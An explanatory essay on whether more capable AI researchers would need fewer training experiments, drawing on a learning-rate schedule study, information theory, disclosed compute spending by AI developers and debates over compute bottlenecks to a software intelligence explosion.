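# Do more capable AI researchers need fewer experiments?

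## What does it mean to need fewer experiments?

In machine learning, programs acquire their abilities from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A researcher who wants to improve such a program usually trains a model with some change and checks whether it is better. Most of these models are discarded. An *experiment* here is a training or evaluation run done to learn something, while a *final training run* produces the model that people will use. Both use *compute*, the processor time needed to train and run models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates suggesting that experiments use more compute than final training runs.

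People disagree about whether far better researchers, human or artificial, would need as many training runs. Some expect reasoning, theory and good judgement to replace much of the trial and error. Others argue that nobody can know what training will do without trying it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "fewer experiments" can mean several different things. An ordinary experiment helps to tell these meanings apart.

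### One change, from idea to result

A neural network is a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts in many small steps. A language model trains on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and its *loss* measures how badly it predicts the next token. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. It is a *hyperparameter*, a setting that the researcher chooses before training starts. Usually the researcher chooses a schedule in which the rate climbs during a short warmup and then falls. For years the default for language models was a smooth, cosine-shaped fall to 10% of the peak rate.

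Suppose somebody proposes lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero instead. The literature does not settle whether this helps. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes decay strategies as unsettled and lists contradictory findings. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), several large projects have moved to a different schedule that holds the rate constant for weeks or months and lowers it only at the end.

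In *Straight to Zero* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues at the chip maker Cerebras Systems tested the straight-line schedule. Like most teams, they began with a *proxy model*, a small model on which researchers test choices meant for a large one. They trained theirs, which had 39 million parameters, with 350 random combinations of the learning rate and three other settings, and kept the best combination. They then compared schedules on models of 111 million parameters, testing each schedule at a range of peak learning rates because a schedule that looks poor at one peak can look good at another.

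A number called the *seed* determines the random starting parameters and the random order of the data. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds end at slightly different losses, so a small gain may be due to chance. Bergsma and colleagues trained their 111-million-parameter models with five seeds and found that the losses differed very little, except where a constant learning rate was set too high.

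In a larger model, with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the best linear decay of the learning rate to zero gave a loss 0.77% lower than the best linear decay to 10% of the peak. The gap widened with longer training. A model trained on 80 tokens per parameter with decay to zero reached a lower loss than one trained on 200 with decay to 10%, using 60% less compute. The main comparison at this size alone tested six schedules at six peak rates, which took 36 runs of roughly six hours each on one Cerebras machine.

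Such a grid takes too much compute to run at the size of a commercial model, so researchers extrapolate with a *scaling law*, a fitted curve that relates loss to a model's size, data or compute. One common form is L(C) = A/C^α + E, where C is compute, E is a floor that extra compute does not lower, and A, α and E are fitted. Bergsma and colleagues fitted a simpler power law to four model sizes, the largest with 2.75 billion parameters, and projected a gain of roughly 2% at 70 billion, though they trained no model near that size.

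### Where the savings could come from

A researcher who can predict a result well enough can skip the run. Bergsma and colleagues had a partial theory that allowed some of this. With AdamW, the standard procedure for updating a language model's parameters, the final parameters amount to a weighted average of all the updates made during training. Update i carries the weight

cᵢ = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ₊₁)(1 − αᵢ₊₂) … (1 − α_T),

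where T is the last step and each α is the learning rate at that step multiplied by a constant called weight decay. The schedule and that constant fix these weights completely, so a researcher can compute them without training anything. They show, for example, that a sudden drop in the learning rate leaves the late updates with hardly any influence, and schedules with such a drop did indeed do worse. The theory treats each update as if it did not depend on the parameters at that moment, which is false, but it predicted the direction of most results. It could not predict how long a training run must be before the new schedule overtakes the old. For that the team had to train models.

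When researchers can't avoid a run, their choice of run affects what they conclude. At 2 tokens per parameter, linearly decaying the learning rate to zero did worse than the alternative at every peak learning rate, but by 20 tokens per parameter it did better. Anyone who had tested the idea only on the shortest runs would have rejected it, and Bergsma and colleagues suspect that this is one reason so few teams had adopted it. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports a similar problem with choosing training data. Small models trained at ordinary learning rates ranked the candidate datasets only roughly as large models did, with a rank correlation below 0.75. Training the same small models at much lower learning rates made the ranking more reliable.

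Researchers can also learn more from runs they have already done. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets to test how well small runs predict which dataset is better for a large one. When they ranked the datasets using models with 150 million parameters, about 80% of the pairwise comparisons held at one billion. But small models do little better than chance on many test questions, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also describes, so counting only right answers discards most of the information a run could provide. When Magnusson and colleagues instead recorded the probability that the model gave to the right answer, several well-known tests became more than 80% predictable from runs that used 0.01% of the large model's compute.

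A researcher can learn even more from a surprising result by asking why it happened. When Bergsma and colleagues compared the schedules in a different codebase, the old one did better at first. They suspected a numerical problem and switched from a low-precision number format to a higher-precision one, which let them raise the learning rate without training breaking down. The new schedule then did better again. They now suggest using the comparison as a diagnostic, because a model of at least 100 million parameters that gains nothing from lowering the learning rate in a straight line to zero is probably training at too low a learning rate.

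### Fewer per advance, almost none, or fewer in total

These savings all relate to the modest claim that better researchers need fewer experiments *per unit of progress*. If two teams have the same goal, the more capable one reaches it with fewer runs or less compute.

A much stronger claim is that sufficiently capable researchers would need almost no experiments. The learning-rate example supports the modest claim but is only weak evidence for this one. The team's theory predicted most of the directions correctly, but they still trained hundreds of models, partly to find the crossover point and partly because nobody had thought of the number format. The example doesn't rule out that a far better theorist could have anticipated both.

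Better researchers could need fewer experiments for each advance and still run more *in total*. The total is the number of advances multiplied by the experiments per advance. A team that needs a fifth as many experiments for each advance but finds ten times as many advances worth pursuing will run twice as many experiments as before. I expect something like this wherever chips are scarce, because a company that saves an experiment can use the chips for its next idea.

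Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives two more reasons the number of experiments might rise. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. And as the easy ideas run out, each new one takes more experiments to find. So a laboratory running more experiments every year is not evidence against the modest claim.

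### Counting in bits

Information theory gives the modest claim a precise form. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose exactly one of 64 training recipes is best, and a researcher has no idea which. Identifying it takes log₂ 64 = 6 bits, and a yes-or-no experiment yields at most 1 bit, so the researcher needs at least six such experiments.

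Reaching six requires good questions. Lecture slides from the University of Liège illustrate this with two guessing games. In one, a player finds a number between 0 and 63 with six questions, each of which halves the possibilities. In the other, a player looks for a submarine in one of 64 squares, guessing one square at a time. The first guess has a 1/64 chance of being right and yields only about 0.12 bits on average. Testing recipes one at a time to see whether each is the winner is like the submarine game.

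A researcher who already knows something about the recipes can need fewer experiments. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a researcher gives to the possible results before running anything. Its uncertainty, or entropy, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the options. The course notes *ORIE 4742* state that entropy is greatest when every option is equally likely. Suppose the researcher divides 90% equally among four recipes and spreads the other 10% over the remaining sixty. The entropy falls from 6 bits to about 2.9, and the best sequence of questions takes about 2.9 on average. Knowledge has roughly halved the average number of experiments, though each experiment is no better than before. But if the best recipe is among the other sixty, the same sequence takes eight or nine questions, more than the six that a researcher with no opinion would need.

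The same arithmetic can be used to value a single run. In 1956, Dennis Lindley proposed that experimenters choose the design with the largest expected information gain. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines this as the amount by which the result reduces entropy, on average. The average is never negative, though *Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that a particular result can leave the experimenter less certain than before.

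If a researcher is already 82% confident of a yes-or-no result, running the experiment still yields about 0.68 bits of information. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt for 82% of the ideas in the test. At that accuracy, each run would still yield about two thirds of a bit, though the average would be lower if the model were well calibrated and surer of some ideas than of others. At 99% confidence, a run yields only 0.08 bits, so skipping it loses little information.

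Better prediction also changes which experiments are worth running. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* derives that, when the noise is the same in every candidate experiment, the best experiment is the one whose result the researcher can least predict. A researcher who gets better at predicting results would therefore drop experiments whose results have become obvious and run others whose results are still uncertain.

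The picture assumes clean answers, but a yes-or-no experiment that gives the wrong answer one time in ten yields at most about 0.53 bits. Measurements can also be too coarse to show a difference. *IMU-1* (2026) reports that a schedule with a late decay exactly matched the cosine default, at a loss of 3.125. Every loss in that comparison is a multiple of 1/64, to the printed precision, which suggests rounding. If so, a tie could hide a difference of up to about 0.016, close to the 0.02 that separated the two straight-line schedules at 610 million parameters.

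The 64 recipes are also a complete list, which real researchers never have. No list of schedules would have included the possibility that the number format was spoiling the comparison. Runs use different amounts of compute, so information per unit of compute is a better guide than information per run. In the main learning-rate experiments, the largest model took nearly 10,000 times the compute of the smallest, by the usual estimate of six times parameters times tokens.

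### Why scarce compute raises the stakes

AI systems are taking over parts of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work done by AI under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Copies of a capable AI researcher could multiply quickly, but adding chips takes years of construction. If every idea still needs its experiments, the extra researchers will have to wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosive acceleration if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they must.

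Economists express the dispute with a formula for output from two inputs, which Forethought applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is the amount of research labour, α sets their relative weight, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. When ρ is negative and compute is fixed, adding labour can speed up progress only to a limit. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a value estimated from American manufacturing, that limit is about sixfold. At −0.2 it is 32-fold, and at zero there is no limit. Forethought thinks a value between −0.2 and 0 is most likely for AI research, partly because the manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Smarter researchers could design better experiments or stop bad ones early. This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a better estimate. Cunningham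 and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate the trade-off from AI companies' own data was inconclusive.

Much depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as central to the dispute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that some innovations help only at large scale, though it allows that automated researchers might get round this. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to remain a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, but thought that such labour could extract far more insight from the same compute. The resulting estimates of the overall pace of AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times today's.

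## Which part of AI compute could better judgement save?

Better judgement could replace experiments but not the final training run. A researcher who already knew how every run would turn out wouldn't need to run a comparison of two learning-rate schedules. The final training run would still be necessary, because knowing the best recipe doesn't produce the trained model's billions of parameters. Epoch AI similarly argues that even if a company with little compute knew how to copy a rival's innovations the moment they appeared, it would still have to start a training run of perhaps three months.

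Better judgement about experiments also saves none of the compute that serves customers. Tom's Hardware analysed Anthropic's compute spending in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), using the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before a planned stock market listing. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. At least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. That estimate doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

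### What developers have disclosed

The best-known estimate, made by Epoch AI in 2025, is that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it doubled the $1 billion.

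It then estimated the cost of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025. For GPT-4.5 it multiplied three ranges: 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle estimate was roughly $400 million. For the other models it estimated the number of arithmetic operations and converted that to dollars. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion.

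This estimate is rough because the investor documents' figures for the last quarter of 2024 are projections and the doubling is a guess. Without the doubling, final runs would make up about 12%. TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, which is consistent with $5 billion of compute but doesn't confirm it. Besides experiments, the other 90% includes generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

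Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their research compute spending. They matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, and priced the final runs using the estimated number of operations, chip efficiency and the rental price. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

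These are shares of spending, and the experimental share of operations would be somewhat lower. Chips sit idle more often during research, between runs or while somebody debugs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

Developers often quote only the cost of the final run. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. This figure explicitly excludes earlier research and ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. If the final run were a tenth of DeepSeek's total, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, the total would be about $56 million, but DeepSeek's real share could be quite different.

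The most detailed records come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that measured its own compute use. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports 813 development runs for the institute's OLMo models, which had up to 13 billion parameters. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of electricity, about a third of the total, and the final runs used 913. Development's share of chip-hours was higher, at 41% (680,000 of 1.65 million).

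A year later, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reported that development took 82% of the compute for the next generation, Olmo 3, or 6.85 million of 8.34 million chip-hours. It compares this with about 50% of *total* compute in the 2025 paper. But that paper gave development as about 50% of *final training* compute, so the share rose more than the comparison suggests.

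### Why the shares differ so much

Some of the difference comes from how runs are classified. In 2025 Morrison and colleagues listed six unreleased models among the final runs, although the institute had trained them for internal experiments. Counting their 84 megawatt-hours as development instead raises development's share of the electricity from 33% to 40%.

Models also go through more stages than they used to. After pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, developers now train it further on selected data, worked examples and preferences between answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. Each stage has its own settings and data to choose, and its final run is usually short. For Olmo 3, development took 97.5% of the compute in the selected-data stage and more than 91% in every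 later stage.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise in development compute to these added stages. By their own figures, the stages seem to be only part of the explanation, because development took 68.5% of the compute even for pretraining alone, compared with 41% for the earlier models. One possible reason for the difference is that the 2025 total covered thirteen fully trained models, so each set of experiments could serve several final runs, while Olmo 3 had only two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

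A company's position relative to its rivals may matter too. A leading company has to find out for itself which ideas work, while a follower can learn from publications, rumours and the leader's models, so followers should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax is also weak evidence, because about 40% of its final-run cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares, although the total still includes any experiments for Hailuo. MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend far more on other research compute than on final runs, so learning from others has not removed their need for experiments.

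The experimental share also depends on how large the company makes its final training run. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. When a company shrinks its final run and keeps its research budget the same, the experimental share rises even though its researchers are no better or worse at choosing experiments.

### How much skill could save

Let E be the experimental share of research compute and F the share of final runs, so that E + F = 1. If more skilled researchers need m times less experimental compute to arrive at the same model, the new total is

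total = E/m + F.

Suppose experiments use 80% of the compute and the final run uses 20% (E = 0.8 and F = 0.2), which is close to Olmo 3. With m = 2.3, a multiplier from one measured comparison of AI researchers, the total falls to 0.8/2.3 + 0.2, or about 0.55. A researcher who needs 2.3 times less compute for experiments therefore needs only about 1.8 times less overall. At m = 10 the total is 0.28. It cannot fall below 0.2, however large m becomes, because the final run remains. This is an example of Amdahl's law in computer science, which says that the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by that part's share of the whole.

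If experiments are a third of a developer's compute, as they were for the institute in 2025, m = 2.3 reduces total compute to 0.81 of its original level, and the floor is 0.67. Perfect foresight would save this developer a third of its compute, less than the 45% saved by the better researcher in the first example.

The table applies the formula to the disclosed figures, treating everything outside the final runs as experiments.

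| Developer | E | Total at m = 2.3 | Total at m = 10 | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 (spending) | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Z.ai (spending) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Olmo 3 (chip-hours) | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| MiniMax (spending) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Earlier OLMo models (electricity) | 0.33 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

These floors are probably too low for the companies, because some of what the table counts as experiments was data generation or the training of unreleased models. Development costs also include failed runs. Good judgement prevents some failures, such as those from a badly chosen setting, but not those from a cluster crash.

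In another respect the floor is too strict, because the formula holds F fixed. Good researchers also find ways to build a model with less compute, such as the learning-rate schedule that Bergsma and colleagues tested. Engineering helps as well. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, the chips that updated the model spent about 75% of their time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers. Better scheduling of answers of different lengths had already avoided an estimated 54% waste. If better methods halved the final run in the first example, the total would fall from 0.55 to 0.45. Skipping experiments alone therefore can't bring the total below 0.2, but other improvements can lower that floor.

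The formula leaves out the compute that AI researchers use to think. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario for the near future of AI, projects that the leading company will use 5–10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments. If that is roughly right, thinking takes much less compute than experiments, though researchers who reasoned at much greater length to avoid runs would need more than 5–10%.

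### Runs that both inform and build

The formula puts each run on one side or the other, but some belong on both. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on worked examples twice, at two learning rates, then merged the two models and continued from there. The runs compared two settings, as an ordinary experiment would, but both also helped to build the final model.

Developers can also turn a promising run into a product. The institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes how, after the first release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1. A researcher who could have picked the best run in advance would have saved the compute spent on any other runs, but would still have needed to do the best one.

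For similar reasons, a model's quoted price can include the cost of experiments. The team estimates that the 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million, based on about 56 days with 1,024 H100 chips at $2 per chip per hour. Those days include evaluations and tests of different learning rates, because the team measured the time from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model.

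Runs that generate training data are harder to classify. The institute used another 4.9 million chip-hours for them, on a different kind of chip, and left them out of the 82%. Much of this work produced text for the model to learn from, which is part of building it. But the team also used some of the compute to learn which problems the model already solved too easily, so they could be discarded. A researcher who could judge a problem's difficulty by reading it would need less compute for this.

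The floor depends heavily on how data generation is classified. Judging by the institute's emissions figures, which follow electricity use, development took about two thirds of the energy, and final runs and data generation took about a sixth each. The floor is 0.19 if data generation is left out and 0.32 if all of it counts as building.

Developers can also learn from a final run what to do in the next one. DeepSeek-V3 reused two architectural designs that DeepSeek had already validated in its predecessor, V2. According to the company, V3 was also the first test at very large scale of training with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and computation than the usual 16-bit ones. DeepSeek needed to train V3 anyway, so it got this evidence without a separate run of that size. Any company that regularly trains large models gets some evidence this way, and the more its researchers can learn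 from it, the fewer separate experiments they need before the next model.

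## Why expect more capable researchers to need fewer experiments?

The savings calculated above depend on m, the factor by which better researchers reduce the compute that experiments use. Nobody can measure m for researchers who don't exist yet, so the case for a very large m rests on arguments. These range from the modest point that many runs are wasteful to the claim that a good enough researcher would need no new runs.

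### Wasted runs

Researchers learn nothing from some runs because of a bug, a badly posed comparison or a predictable result. In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) note that even at leading companies, medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. They imagine AI programmers, as good as the best humans and much cheaper, who check every experiment for bugs, watch it as it runs and stop it once the answer is clear. They guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.2 to 2. If the supply of compute stays fixed, research that goes twice as fast uses half as much compute per advance, so their guess implies 17% to 50% less compute per advance.

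Kokotajlo and Lifland then list further gains from AI systems that match the best human researchers at everything, including better experimental design and smaller experiments. Multiplied together, these gains would make research 417 times faster, but they reject that figure as too high and adopt 25. The higher figure is probably too high partly because the savings overlap. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 40 have bugs and 50 have predictable results, including 30 with both faults. Avoiding all the faulty runs would leave 40, whereas multiplying the two savings as if they were independent would give 30.

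The savings from removing waste are also limited. If half of all runs are useless, a researcher who avoids all of them needs half as many runs, and any further savings have to come from the useful ones.

The waste could be much larger if the value of experiments follows a power law, with a few runs worth far more than the rest. Under a power law in which the best 20% of runs produce 80% of the value, the best 1% produce about 53%. A researcher who could pick out that 1% in advance would make about half the progress with a hundredth of the runs.

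There is little direct evidence that experiments in machine learning follow such a law. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* finds one in the size of successive world records for finishing video games quickly, but that is little evidence about the value of an ordinary attempt. An estimate by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is slightly more relevant. He estimates in *Machines of Loving Grace* that biologists make perhaps one major discovery a year and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress.

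A steep curve also helps only those who can recognise the valuable runs beforehand. Someone who skips half the runs at random loses, on average, half the value. Amodei thinks this skill matters a great deal in biology, because the same few people often make several of the major discoveries. He adds that many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of bacteria's immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Both points give his view some support, but successful scientists also attract money and good students, which makes their next discovery more likely. The CRISPR example relies on hindsight, and doesn't show how many equally promising ideas led nowhere.

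### From the median researcher to the best

People already differ in how much they get out of their experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research at their company would go if everyone were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4.

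Part of that gap comes from engineering. The median answer for *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, was 3.25, which is the better guide to m. If experiments use 80% of a developer's compute, m = 3.25 lowers total compute to about 45% of its original level.

A real company would gain less, because it already employs its best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that moving from today's mixed workforce to one made up entirely of the best gives a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25. The same reasoning applied to taste gives a factor of about 1.8, which would lower total compute only to 0.64.

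Eight answers are too few to establish the number. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, a 93% confidence interval for the median would run from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest. They were instead friends of two forecasters, and they were guessing about a hypothetical company.

Luck may explain part of the perceived gap between researchers. Imagine 1,000 equally skilled researchers who each try ten ideas, where each idea has a 5% chance of success. Most will have no successes, and the average will be half a success. Yet about one researcher will have four or more, at least eight times the average. Colleagues would naturally credit that person with exceptional taste.

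Experience is another possible explanation. A researcher who has seen thousands of results should predict the next one better than a newcomer, and so need fewer new experiments, although that experience came from earlier experiments.

High salaries are weaker evidence of vastly superior skill than they seem. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* says the best-paid researchers may earn over a hundred times as much as an average postdoctoral researcher in AI, but calls vastly superior skill the "naive explanation". A small advantage in skill can justify very high pay when it applies to a large budget. Somebody who makes a billion dollars' worth of experiments 3% more productive is worth $30 million a year to the company. A commenter on Forethought's note about compute bottlenecks says famous researchers also help a company raise money.

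### Beyond the best human

Even if the gap between people is smaller than the survey suggests, it would be odd if the benefits of skill stopped exactly at today's best researcher. Another commenter on the same note argues this by imagining a company of aliens with OpenAI's resources. The aliens think ten times more slowly than humans, and their best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. The commenter expects this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff are ten times faster than OpenAI's and all as good as OpenAI's best should progress perhaps ten times faster.

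Tom Davidson, who wrote the note, replies that the symmetry can fail. The aliens might write code too slowly to keep their chips busy, in which case more compute wouldn't help them. Researchers at real companies constantly ask for more compute, which suggests that their position is different. But Davidson doesn't find his own reply very convincing, because even the aliens could use extra chips to search through designs automatically.

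A forum comment, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, extrapolates much further. It starts from a guess that the very best researchers have about ten times the taste of those at the 90th percentile, even though their brains, genes and experience are almost the same. If such small differences matter so much, a population trillions of times larger should include people with at least ten times the taste of today's best. Minds with very different designs, which evolution never tried, could be better still.

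Suppose taste has a lognormal distribution, meaning that each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor. If we start with the comment's tenfold gap and a million researchers, a population a trillion times larger would contain somebody about 14 times better than today's best. The survey's figure of 3.25 for a company of 1,000 people gives only about six times. Both calculations assume that the distribution keeps its shape far beyond anyone ever observed, but today's data would look the same if taste had a ceiling just above the best living researcher.

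Kokotajlo and Lifland similarly extrapolate beyond the best human researcher. They define a "superintelligent AI researcher" as one that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. If that gap is a factor of 3.25, twice the gap is a factor of 3.25 squared, or roughly 10, so such a researcher would need about a tenth of the experimental resources for the same progress. They guess that the limit is at least a thousand times the best human's level, but call their reasoning about it highly speculative.

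AI researchers might also use their taste to build successors with twice as much. If each doubling took less time than the one before, taste would grow faster than exponentially. For example, if the first doubling took a year and each later one took 80% as long as the last, even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years. The comment calls this a "tastularity", after the technological singularity. The doublings would have to stop somewhere, though, and nobody knows whether they would speed up at all.

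The comment concludes that with enough taste "you don't need to do experiments at all", because the results already available would be enough to design the next system. This doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A researcher who is 1,000 times better at choosing experiments still needs a thousandth as many. To need none, the researcher would have to find the answer in existing results, and sometimes it isn't there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that people greatly underestimate how much a superior mind could infer from little evidence. But if two training methods would have produced identical results in every run so far, even such a mind couldn't tell from those results which will do better in the next.

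A reply to the comment proposes a more practical way to get superhuman taste. Developers could train an AI system to predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, far more than any person could practise on, and then run only those whose predicted value justified the resources needed. The results would give the system clear feedback. This is probably the most promising route to a large m, since it doesn't depend on unusual brains. But someone would first have to run all those training experiments, and the system's predictions may be poor for ideas unlike those in its training.

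### Simulating a run by thought

Davidson's note also includes a thought experiment that he tentatively credits to the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Training a neural network is a very long series of additions and multiplications. An unlimited number of AI researchers could do these in their heads and so learn the result without running the experiment on a computer. Davidson says this is obviously not feasible in practice, but he uses it to show that thinking can, in principle, fully replace the compute set aside for experiments.

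By a rough estimate, AI researchers would be millions of times slower than a chip if they did an experiment's arithmetic through their own reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a leading company in 2027 that uses the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips to run 200,000 AI researchers, each producing 400 tokens a second, for a total of 80 million tokens a second. Even on the generous assumption that each token completes one arithmetic operation, a single modern chip, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would be about 12.5 million times faster than the whole workforce.

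Training a language model with 111 million parameters on 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. One chip at full speed could finish in about 25 minutes. The 200,000 researchers would need nearly 600 years to simulate the same training run. Each operation they simulated would use roughly six trillion real ones, because the researchers themselves run on chips.

So the researchers in the thought experiment would still be carrying out the training run step by step, but in a different place and with vastly more computation. To save compute, they would need a way to predict the result in fewer operations than the run itself takes, and the thought experiment gives no reason to think one exists.

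### Many routes to better AI

Davidson also argues that there may be several ways to build much better AI, and only one of them has to work without many large experiments. The claim that compute must limit progress assumes that research is held back by its weakest link, whereas he suggests looking at the strongest. Researchers might learn to extrapolate from small runs or design much better ones. They might improve the *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and check its work. Or they might start a "data flywheel", in which each model produces better training data for the next. With plenty of AI labour, a company would shift its effort to whichever route needed the least compute.

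How much it helps to have several routes depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. If four routes each have an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 76%, but it is still 30% if they all depend on the same unknown fact.

The routes probably share some weaknesses. A better scaffold may need no training, but researchers still have to run the model on test problems to find out whether it helps. They also can't be sure how valuable new training data is until they train a model on it. Small runs are still experiments, and a method that works in a small model can fail in a large one. Davidson's argument is therefore a good reason to expect each advance to need less compute, but a much weaker reason to expect researchers to need almost no experiments.

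Scaffolding might also produce quick improvements and then run out, leaving only the routes that need large runs. Davidson himself puts the chance of an extreme acceleration at only 10–40%, where "extreme" means that software improvements within a year are worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, without new hardware. His case draws partly on economic models of how labour replaces capital, but Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

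### Taste has to come from somewhere

The main reply to these arguments is that researchers learn taste from experiments. Experienced researchers can sense which runs will be informative because they have seen many runs in the same area, directly or through other people's reports. Even the best reasoner would lack this sense in an unfamiliar field. Reasoning can improve the choice of experiments, but researchers still need experiments to learn facts that nobody has observed.

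Taste also goes stale. Intuitions formed on last year's models may mislead a researcher working on this year's, and the faster the field moves, the sooner they expire. A simple model shows what follows. Let x be the number of experiments a team sees each month, e the taste it gains from each, and δ the fraction of its taste that expires each month. Taste settles at the level where gains equal losses:

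taste = e·x/δ.

If monthly progress is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, then

progress = e·x²/δ.

On these assumptions, a team that halves its experiments eventually makes a quarter of the progress, because its research taste also falls by half. To make the same progress with half the experiments, it would have to learn four times as much from each. The effect on a single team is smaller than the model predicts, because the team can also learn from other people's experiments. The model applies better to a whole field in which everyone cuts back at the same time.

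More thinking can compensate to some extent. A researcher might think of many experiments and run only the best. If the experiments' values follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 proposals is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten, so a hundred times as much thinking adds little. Under the power law described earlier, where 20% of runs produce 80% of the value, the best of 1,000 would be worth about fifty times the best of ten. But this only works if the researcher can identify the best proposal without running it, which again takes taste.

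Thousands of copies of an AI researcher could pool what they learn, whereas a human expert sees only a small part of a field's experiments. The copies could also study old research logs, although that knowledge would become outdated too. In the discussion of his note, Davidson accepts that AI systems will be weakest where they have the least experience, but he expects them to learn more from each example and to gather experience in every part of AI research at once.

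This reply is a convincing argument against the idea of a researcher who never needs new experiments, but it barely weakens the more modest claim that better researchers need fewer. In the simple model, raising e reduces the number of experiments needed for the same progress, though only by a factor of the square root of the improvement in e.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Amodei takes a position between the two sides. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much one more unit adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing from hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests applying this idea to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and what limits progress once intelligence is plentiful.

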